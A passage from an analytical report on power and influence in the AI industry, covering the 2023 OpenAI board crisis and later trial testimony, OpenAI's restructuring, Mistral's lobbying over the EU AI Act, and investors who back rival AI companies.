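McCauley and Toner, two of the six directors, both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Fan and Nguyen describe them as adherents of effective altruism, along with Holden Karnofsky, who had held the board seat tied to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

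### The five days

Around noon on Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman on a video call. Microsoft found out about a minute before the public did. OpenAI (2023) said Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it gave no example. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed him.

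Microsoft first said in a statement that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien 2023). But by Saturday Microsoft and several investment firms, including Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital, were reportedly working to bring Altman back. Altman gathered advisers at his house in San Francisco, including Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, and Chris Lehane, a communications consultant. The New Yorker later reported that Chesky had sent a journalist negative information about the board. The directors agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass.

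On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's Satya Nadella as mediator. Murati, whom the directors had promoted two days earlier, was pushing for Altman's return. The directors had trouble finding somebody else to run the company. Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned the job down. Dario Amodei declined to discuss a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic.

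Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, accepted. He had been in the first group of founders at Y Combinator, which Altman later ran. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear soon threatened to resign too unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter, which 745 of 770 employees eventually signed. They threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They told the directors, "You are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly apologised for his part in the removal.

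Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman would return as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman would rejoin the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. D'Angelo stayed as a director. Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat.

### What each side could withhold

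| Party | What it could withhold | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The directors | Altman's job and their own resignations | Held out for four days, then negotiated |
| Microsoft | Computing power and much of a $10 billion investment | Offered jobs to Altman and the whole staff |
| Thrive Capital | A pending purchase of employees' shares, valuing OpenAI at $86 billion | Worked for Altman's return; the sale then went ahead |
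| The employees | Their work | 97 per cent threatened to leave |

Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion by then, and much of its investment was in cloud computing that OpenAI needed to train and run its models. There is no public record of Nadella threatening to cut it off, and he may not have needed to, because the directors could see the danger. This is fairly close to Lukes's example of US Steel, whose reputation alone was enough to keep people in Gary, Indiana, from raising the issue of air pollution.

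The staff letter threatening mass resignation probably decided the dispute, and Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made the threat credible. OpenAI's researchers could have found work almost anywhere, but they would have scattered to different employers. Microsoft offered them the chance to keep working together under Sam Altman, with plenty of computing power. Without that offer, many would still have signed, but the board would have had more reason to think that most of them were bluffing.

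No one can say how far the employees acted out of loyalty and how far out of concern for their money. Many stood to become rich from the share sale, which was at risk as long as Altman was out. The independent directors had no shares, which was meant to keep their judgement free of financial interest, but it also left them with little to offer employees whose money was at risk.

Fan and Nguyen conclude that investors and employees neutered the board. That is mostly right, but in the settlement the directors kept Altman off the new board, though only for a few months, and one of them remained on it.

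### What witnesses said at the 2026 trial

For more than two years, the public had little sworn evidence about why the board acted. The trial of Musk's lawsuit, which failed because he had sued too late, supplied some. Toner testified by video that the dispute began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, and that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" (Newsday). Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying", according to RTÉ. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* makes the weaker claim that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. In both accounts, his doubts started well before Altman reduced his role at the company in October 2023, so the demotion may explain the timing but can't be the whole explanation.

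Murati's testimony is the most awkward for both sides. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she was concerned that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that she said he had at times deceived her. Yet she had campaigned for his return. She evidently thought that he was unreliable but that OpenAI would be worse off, or would not survive, without him. Many of the 745 signatories may have thought something similar, so the letter is poor evidence that they found him honest.

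"I was not trying to deceive the board," Altman testified, adding that there had been misunderstandings and that the directors had handled his removal badly (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). Musk's lawyer said that four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, had sworn that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

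None of the four is disinterested. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute, and Sutskever and Murati later founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever is the most persuasive of them because he also had a great deal to lose by damaging OpenAI's reputation. He put his stake in the company at about $7 billion (ABC7 News).

While questioning Altman at the trial, Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman's conditions for returning included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval (California Insider). Musk was suing Microsoft too and wanted to show that it had taken over the board, but some evidence supports a milder version of the claim. Bloomberg reported during the dispute that investors had drawn up a list of possible directors that included Taylor, and the employees asked for Taylor by name in their letter.

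### Honesty, or one circle against another

On one account, the directors had good reasons for losing trust in Altman but explained them terribly. They could have mentioned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name and was financed by Microsoft and other outsiders, but that Altman controlled until 2024. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned it. OpenAI has answered that the arrangement was temporary and he had no financial interest in the fund, but an employee or a journalist could still have checked so specific a complaint. Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. In November 2023 the staff heard only that he had not been candid, and read in an internal memo that there had been no malfeasance.

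A law firm investigated and reported in March 2024 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which leaves open whether his conduct would have justified removal. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders cannot tell how the investigators weighed the complaints that witnesses later repeated under oath.

The other account is that people tied to effective altruism tried to take control of OpenAI, and that Silicon Valley's investors and founders took it back. Fan and Nguyen lean towards the first half. They argue that the movement's uniform outlook narrowed the board's thinking, and suggest that ideological commitments and links to Anthropic's funders may have affected its decisions. The approach to Amodei fits their suspicion, but the directors also approached Friedman and Wang, who had no comparable links to the movement. More importantly, McCauley and Toner had only two votes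 and could not act without Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever had worked with Altman for eight years and, according to the trial evidence, started the effort to remove him. The winning side was content to keep D'Angelo on the board.

Shared ties may still have mattered. If two directors who already worried about dangerous AI thought an executive had misled them about safety, they would probably take it more seriously than other directors would. That influence would not amount to a plot or require anyone to have taken instructions from a donor.

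The rival-circles account is much better at explaining Altman's return. Within a day he had help from investors, well-known founders and the head of one of the world's largest companies, while the directors struggled to find anyone willing to replace him. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, said after the trial that AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures" (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). In November 2023 the directors had the legal authority to remove Altman, but they knew too few of those people, or at least too few who would help them.

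### The old board and the new one

| Period | Directors | Main backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | OpenAI's founders, technology entrepreneurs, AI policy |
| After the settlement | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | Large software companies, the US Treasury, technology |
| Added in March 2024 | Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | The Gates Foundation, Sony, the grocery-delivery company Instacart |
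| Added by October 2025 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter, Adebayo Ogunlesi | The National Security Agency, academic AI research, infrastructure investment |
| Added in 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince, Paul Christiano | Banking, AI alignment |

In March 2024 The Information described the old board as "a quirky group of academics and techies" and said the new appointments showed that OpenAI wanted people to take its directors seriously. Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo all sat on the boards of large public companies, so OpenAI gained several interlocks at once. OpenAI had also faced criticism over the board chosen in November, and members of the Congressional Black Caucus had pointed out that its three members were all white men.

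The bankers who joined in July 2026 continued the trend towards finance. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and was once a partner at Sequoia, an OpenAI shareholder that had wanted Altman back. Vince runs the bank BNY and spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where Vélez had also worked, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Their former employers do not show how they will vote, but few of the newer directors come from the circle that worried about extinction risk. Christiano clearly does, and some of Kolter's research is on AI safety.

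Summers was still a director when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. He resigned that November, days after a congressional committee released emails he had exchanged with Jeffrey Epstein after Epstein's 2008 conviction. Summers said he was ashamed of his conduct and was stepping back from public commitments. The emails made it hard for OpenAI to keep him, but nothing in them is known to have affected the company's decisions.

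### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2024, investors again tried to reduce the nonprofit's power, this time through a contract. They invested $6.6 billion on the condition that OpenAI remove both the cap on their returns and the nonprofit's control within two years. If it didn't, Fan and Nguyen explain, they could take back their money or renegotiate the price. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the nonprofit, spent about a year reviewing the plans.

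The investors got half of what they wanted on 28 October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. The conversion removed the profit caps but left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Formal authority was more effective than in 2023, probably because state officials could block the conversion and had no jobs or share sale to lose.

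| Owner of OpenAI Group | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.5% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 23.3% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 54.2% |

The Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes have shrunk in almost the same proportion, as happens when a company issues new shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. That included $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, which pay out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, because it was giving up all the profits above the caps.

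The Foundation controls OpenAI Group despite holding a minority stake, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Microsoft holds slightly more shares but appoints no directors. However, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company also run it. Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, does not sit on the company's board and attends its meetings only as a non-voting observer.

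Christiano has the same status and sits on Kolter's committee, which can halt the release of a model. He also remains an adviser to the US government's AI testing centre, where he has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment drew criticism that AI companies hire officials to gain influence over regulation (Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026)). The recusal addresses the direct conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's best-qualified evaluators away from evaluations.

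The restructuring also removed the board's power to end Microsoft's access by deciding that OpenAI has built AGI. An independent panel now has to verify any such claim, and Microsoft keeps its access until 2032 even if the panel agrees. In return, Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025). If the directors dismissed Altman again, Microsoft would have less to fear and OpenAI could buy cloud computing elsewhere, but the employees could still walk out.

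## Mistral, French officials and the EU AI Act

In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments were trying to remove binding rules for models like OpenAI's from the European Union's AI Act. Critics attributed much of this effort to Mistral, a Paris start-up with about 20 employees, and to one of its co-founders, who had been France's digital minister until 2022.

### A former minister among the founders

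Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta, founded Mistral on 28 April 2023. Cédric O joined them as a co-founder and adviser. O advised President Emmanuel Macron on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019 and then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He held his Mistral shares through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo, and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the transcript of his sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites reports that the shares earned him €23 million, presumably on paper, since Mistral is not listed.

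Mistral raised €105 million within about four weeks. Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm, led the round, and Eric Schmidt also invested. The French investors included the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and Bpifrance, the state investment bank, so the French state owned a small part of a company whose regulation it was negotiating. Another co-founding adviser, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, sits on Mistral's board and runs the health insurer Alan, which shares investors with Mistral (Fortune, *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive*, 2025).

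### What Parliament wanted from developers

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, set strict rules for risky ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. That approach did not suit a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can both write poems and screen job applicants.

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a new article, 28b, for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) sets out the main duties. Developers would have had to show the authorities how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. The article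 applied to small companies as well as large ones.

By October the negotiators for Parliament, the Commission and the national governments were discussing a stricter top tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into it.

O told the inquiry that the Commission had "woken up" to large models because of "Elon Musk's letter", meaning the pause letter of March 2023. If he was right, the circle worried about extinction from AI prompted the rules that Mistral fought. The letter may have added urgency, but Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022.

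### The lobbying contacts on record

Mistral quickly gained access to senior policymakers. Just over two months after it was founded, its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital policy department. Macron also invited Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Mensch and O both joined a committee on generative AI set up by the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne. Google and Meta also had seats on it. That summer Mistral opened a lobbying office, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023).

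Polu's remark is the most direct evidence that access changed anything, but it could just as easily refer to public money for AI as to the AI Act.

O also started an open letter with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose venture fund La Famiglia had invested in Mistral. The 150 European companies that signed it warned of disproportionate costs and a threat to Europe's "technological sovereignty". Two of the three people who started the letter had a financial interest in Mistral.

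Germany's leading AI start-up, Aleph Alpha, got at least as much access to government as Mistral did, with no former digital minister among its founders. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. Aleph Alpha argued that the law should cover applications, not models, and the German government adopted the argument. But in April an internal memo had already recommended making the economy ministry "visible" in AI because of all the press coverage. Politicians in both countries wanted a national AI company to support, so French officials would probably have welcomed Mistral without O, though he may have made its case faster and better.

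American companies lobbied on a much larger scale. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording for dozens of articles.

### The joint paper and the December compromise

The three governments set out their position in a joint paper that reached the press on 19 and 20 November. They supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). They opposed statutory rules for foundation models, calling such rules untested (Table.Media's *AI Act*, 2023). They also wanted no penalties at first (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*,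 2023). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described the position as a U-turn under pressure from domestic AI companies.

The code would have covered small providers as well as large ones, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. That is odd if the governments wanted to spare start-ups, since they could have asked for an exemption for small companies.

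Parliament and the governments reached a compromise in December after 36 hours of talks. The table compares Parliament's version with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| Duty | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks to safety, rights and society | Every foundation model | Only models with "systemic risk" | Most developers |
| Independent experts | Required | Developers may do the testing themselves | Developers |
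| Environmental impact | Reporting and reduction | Energy use, in technical documents | Developers, mostly |
| Technical documentation | Every foundation model | Every model except open ones without systemic risk | Developers of open models, including Mistral |
| Training data | Public summary of copyrighted material | Public summary of all training content, plus a copyright policy | Copyright holders |
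| Disclosure of AI-generated content | Required | Required | No change |
| Fines | Yes | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Parliament |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same amount of text, it would need about 1.08 × 10²⁵, and its developer would face heavier duties.

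In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that only GPT-4 was above the threshold, whereas about ten providers had been expected to fall into the top tier proposed in October. The concession was large, but it shrinks as companies train bigger models.

The three governments lost on the main point, because they had wanted a code without penalties and got a law with fines. The result is closer to Microsoft's 13 October request to regulate only the most capable models. That doesn't show that Microsoft caused it, because a compromise between the negotiators would probably have looked roughly the same. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder credited "a lot of work" for improvements near the end.

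### Microsoft's investment

In late February 2024 Microsoft announced that it had invested €15 million in Mistral and would offer Mistral's models through its Azure cloud service. The investment would convert into shares at Mistral's next funding round. Some EU lawmakers suspected that France had really been lobbying for Microsoft, but a French official said the government had not known about the deal (The Star's *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says* (2024)).

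Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the talks had taken "some months of work". They therefore overlapped with the lobbying, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The overlap is embarrassing for Mistral, which had told officials that Europe needed an alternative to the American companies. But it is weak evidence that Mistral was acting for Microsoft, because the investment was only a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first round, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

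### From product safety to independence

The Commission first treated AI as a product that might injure people or treat them unfairly, and asked which uses were dangerous. Cédric O shifted the question to whether Europe could develop its own models when he wrote that the draft in effect prohibited European large language models from emerging. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, similarly said that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. In these terms, imposing a safety duty appeared to benefit the United States.

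The framing was persuasive partly because Europe did depend on American companies. Nearly all the leading developers were American, and the same paperwork would have been harder for a European company with 20 employees than for Google. But the rules would also have applied to American companies selling in Europe, and Mistral relied on American investors from the start.

The argument continued after the dispute over the Act ended. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's public affairs director, told an audience in Paris in 2024 that the founders had seen a need for models with a European and French cultural outlook (Ville de Paris (2025)). The left-wing opposition MP Sophia Chikirou warned in a written question to the government, *Préserver Mistral AI*, that France would lose technological sovereignty if Apple took over the company. In May 2026, Mensch testified before an inquiry into digital dependence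 and the risks to French independence.

In 2023 Mistral had used the argument to ask for lighter duties. Mensch now used it to ask for public spending to go to European AI, warning that France could otherwise become a "vassal state". He estimated that public bodies provided 20 per cent of Mistral's software revenue, half of it from France, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). American investors were meanwhile making a similar case against regulation, with China as the rival.

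### The case for an advocate

Mistral had good reason to hire someone who could explain its costs to officials, though that person didn't have to be a recent minister who owns shares in the company. Mensch told the inquiry that five of Mistral's roughly 1,000 employees worked on compliance, which was tedious but affordable. In 2023, five people would have been nearly a quarter of the staff. The five also deal with data protection and copyright, so the AI Act accounts for only part of the burden. Mensch added that new rules tend to favour large companies because they can pay lobbyists to shape how the rules apply, and the Commission's meeting records support this claim.

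Corporate Europe Observatory also accuses O of changing sides, because he told a New York conference as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation". O testified that his views had not changed by "one iota". He said he had always supported rules on how people use AI and objected only to rules on the technology itself, which negotiators had introduced in September 2023.

The distinction is real, and there is some evidence that O has been consistent. His new company makes and sells educational AI products to parents, and he told the MPs that he regretted the delay to rules on high-risk uses even though those rules would not help his business. His account of the timing is less convincing, because Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models in June 2023, and he attacked them in his open letter that month. He also told the inquiry that developers need authorisation if they train models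 with more than a certain amount of computing power, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

### What the ethics authority decided

A French minister who wants to take private work within three years of leaving office needs an opinion from the HATVP, the authority for transparency in public life. In June 2022 it allowed O to set up his consultancy on certain conditions. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that these barred him from lobbying former government colleagues or owning shares in technology companies. The text of HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) is narrower:

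- O could not advise or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped to make decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. Mistral did not exist when he was in office.
- He could not lobby the economy, finance, local government and digital ministries until 20 May 2025. For three years he also could not lobby serving ministers who had been in government with him, or his former staff.
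- The authority merely suggested that he consult it before taking on a digital client or buying a stake in a digital company.

The conditions did not mention EU institutions, and the French president is not formally a member of the government, so a meeting with Viola or a dinner with Macron would not obviously have broken the conditions. Contact with Borne is harder to judge because she had served in government with O, but sitting on a committee she had appointed is not clearly lobbying. A call from O to the economy ministry about the AI Act would have been a breach, and an investigation would have to establish whether he made such a call.

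The HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on Cédric O, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). No outcome is publicly known. The authority then approved his seat on the board of the digital company Solocal (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024)) and his education company (HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024)), with similar conditions. Neither opinion mentions Mistral, and each covers only the job it describes, so they do not clear him.

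In February 2026 an MP described O's case, without naming him, to the authority's president, Jean Maïa. Maïa answered that it raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026). The authority forbids fewer than 10 per cent of moves and attaches conditions to 75 per cent. France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, had already found in *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025) that monitoring was haphazard and sanctions very rare. Moves like O's were common. The watchdog Observatoire des multinationales collected more than 500 examples of people moving between French public life and business from January 2022 to January 2025.

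### New shareholders and the rules in force

In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, with about 11 per cent. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral was worth €12 billion and that venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of it. He said he would have liked European ones but that there were none. ASML's investment makes Mistral's claim to independence more credible. ASML is also a Mistral customer and has its own interests in European policy.

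The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers followed a year later. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, so the self-regulation that the three governments wanted returned as a supplement to the law. Large American companies also lobbied over the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach" (Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*) and refused to sign the final version, which Mistral signed.

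In July 2025 Mensch and ASML's chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. By May 2026 the duties on models, which O had opposed, were already in force, but lawmakers were preparing to postpone the rules he had supported on high-risk uses.

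## Investors who own shares in rival AI companies

Lightspeed, the venture capital firm that led Mistral's first funding round, also led a $3.5 billion round in Anthropic in March 2025, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Eric Schmidt was an early backer of both companies. A decade ago, most venture capitalists would have called investing in rivals a conflict of interest, but it is now common. The best figures on shared investors are for Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest start-ups in the field.

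### How many investors back both companies

In an analysis reported by NDTV in June 2026, the magazine Wired found that roughly 90 investors had put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI. Wired used data from PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment. A New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted in September raised the number to at least 95. By then PitchBook listed about 300 investors in Anthropic and 230 in OpenAI, so about 435 different investors (300 + 230 − 95) owned shares in at least one of the companies.

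| The 95 as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's investors | 95 / 230 | 41% |
| Anthropic's investors | 95 / 300 | 32% |
| Investors in either company | 95 / 435 | 22% |

The last row shows that nearly four in five investors chose only one of the two companies. It is a better guide to whether the companies have the same backers than the 41 per cent figure, which is high partly because OpenAI has fewer investors.

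It is also unclear how much of the overlap is due to chance, because nobody knows how many investors could realistically have bought these shares. If both companies had drawn their backers at random from the same 726 investors, they would share about 95 of them (300 × 230 / 726). The actual overlap is unremarkable if the pool was about that size, but far more than chance would produce if it was several thousand.

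PitchBook's lists include investors who bought their shares from employees or earlier backers. Such an investor may never have spoken to anyone who runs the company, yet counts the same as Sequoia Capital, which helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in 2026. The lists can also omit the individual investors behind a fund. In 2024 Menlo Ventures set up a $750 million fund that pooled many small investors' money to buy Anthropic shares, and Menlo controls it as a single entity.

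About 30 of the 90 shared investors in June were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often diversify their investments. The change is more surprising among the venture capital firms and individual investors who made up the rest. Many of the shared investors had also backed Elon Musk's xAI.

### How the rule against backing rivals broke down

Venture capitalists used to pick one company in a new market, buy a large part of it and help to run it. Accel Partners owned 11.4 per cent of Facebook when it went public in 2012, and an Accel partner sat on the board. Benchmark had a similar stake in Uber, and a Benchmark investor had been an Uber director. Founders would have been reluctant to share their plans with someone whose firm also owned part of a competitor.

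The rule still had some force in 2023, when Dario Amodei and a colleague visited Guy Oseary, a Hollywood talent manager who runs the investment firm Sound Ventures. Oseary liked Anthropic, but his firm already owned shares in OpenAI. According to a person familiar with the matter, Sound Ventures asked both Sam Altman and Amodei for permission, got it, and became one of the first firms to back both companies.

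When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, it asked the investors not to put money into Anthropic, xAI, the AI search company Perplexity or Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory Ilya Sutskever founded. The Information reported that the request was not contractually binding and carried no penalty. One investor who had put in a large sum said OpenAI's objection would not be enough to stop them from investing in a rival.

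By February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both seeking very large sums from many of the same investors. *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* (Torrence and Mascarenhas, 2026) called this "a practice that was once taboo". Ethan Choi of Khosla Ventures told the Los Angeles Times that some firms had "lowered the bar for conflicts". Khosla has backed only OpenAI, so Choi had a reason to draw attention to this, but the two companies' investor lists support his claim.

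The amount of money involved probably explains most of the change. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public, while OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion. A start-up that needs so much can't easily turn away everyone who owns shares in a competitor, and investors were afraid of missing both companies. These companies have hundreds of backers and few board seats, so most investors learn less about a company's plans than Accel's partner did at Facebook, and the old objection is somewhat weaker. In *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, Mascarenhas compares the new approach to buying an index fund.

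Anthropic could still demand loyalty from banks because they wanted its fees. It kept the bankers who worked on its 2026 stock market listing away from OpenAI work for six months, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI had been in a different position with its investors in 2024 because it wanted their money.

### Measuring concentration across the industry

AI companies share investors, but they also buy from one another, form partnerships and own parts of one another. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to map all of these ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 developers of large AI models and searched Google for news about each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who was connected to whom, and how. The researchers checked 50 of these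 records by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check most of the other five because the source page had disappeared or would not open.

The analysis of concentration includes only established ties between companies, which leaves 3,677 companies. The *Gini coefficient*, often used to measure income inequality, is 0 if every company has the same number of ties and approaches 1 if one company has nearly all of them. For these companies it is 0.835. The best-connected tenth, about 368 companies, account for 80 per cent of the ties.

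The *Herfindahl index*, the sum of every company's squared share of the ties, gives more weight to the very largest companies. Two companies with half the ties each would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The reciprocal of that score, 2, is the number of equal companies that would produce it. If one company had 80 per cent of the ties and the other 20, the index would be 0.68 and the reciprocal about 1.5. The AI network contains 3,677 companies, but its index is 0.020 and its reciprocal is 51, so its ties are as concentrated as if 51 companies shared them equally.

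| Ties counted | Companies | Gini | Top tenth's share | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 0.012 | 83 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 0.054 | 18 |

Investment is less concentrated than the network as a whole, while computing is more concentrated. An AI company that falls out with an investor can probably find another, but it has fewer sources of chips to choose from.

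Some of the concentration comes from how the researchers searched. They looked for news about 36 companies, so those companies were bound to have more recorded ties than the others. If each of the 36 had the same number of ties, all to outsiders, and the other 3,641 companies shared those ties equally, the Gini coefficient would still be 0.49, the top tenth of companies would have 55 per cent of the ties, and the Herfindahl index would be equivalent to 143 equal companies. The real figures show much more concentration than this, so the industry does seem concentrated, though less than the headline figures suggest. Google ranks first for both number of ties and betweenness, but the researchers searched for it twice, as Google AI and as DeepMind, before merging the two.

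The study also counts a tie once for every month in which a document mentions it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months, so publicity adds to a company's total. A small software contract counts as much as a multibillion-dollar stake. Cen and colleagues point out that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

The conclusion that concentration is rising is stated too confidently. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have risen since late 2023, but so has the reciprocal of the Herfindahl index, which indicates less concentration. All three measures can rise together if many small companies join the network while the group at the top also grows.

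The researchers left out individuals, which is the study's main limitation for questions about elite influence. Its figures omit Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, Schmidt's personal shares and directors who sit on two boards. They also omit private agreements, because the study uses only public documents in English. Its map of companies is still evidence against the idea that the industry is a single circle. OpenAI and Anthropic have many investors in common, but they do business in different groups. A standard method for finding clusters puts OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir.

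### The law on shared directors

American law has no general ban on owning shares in competitors, but Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 states that "no person shall, at the same time, serve as a director or officer" of two competing corporations. Holding both positions is itself the offence, so prosecutors do not have to show that prices rose or that anyone shared a secret.

The AI boom has turned some old board seats into awkward ones. Meyer (2023), in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards*, describes three examples from the end of 2023:

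- Reid Hoffman was a director of Microsoft and had co-founded Inflection AI, whose assistant competed with Microsoft's. He had also joined the board of Tome, which made a rival to PowerPoint.
- Marc Andreessen was a director of Meta, while his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and the chatbot company Character AI.
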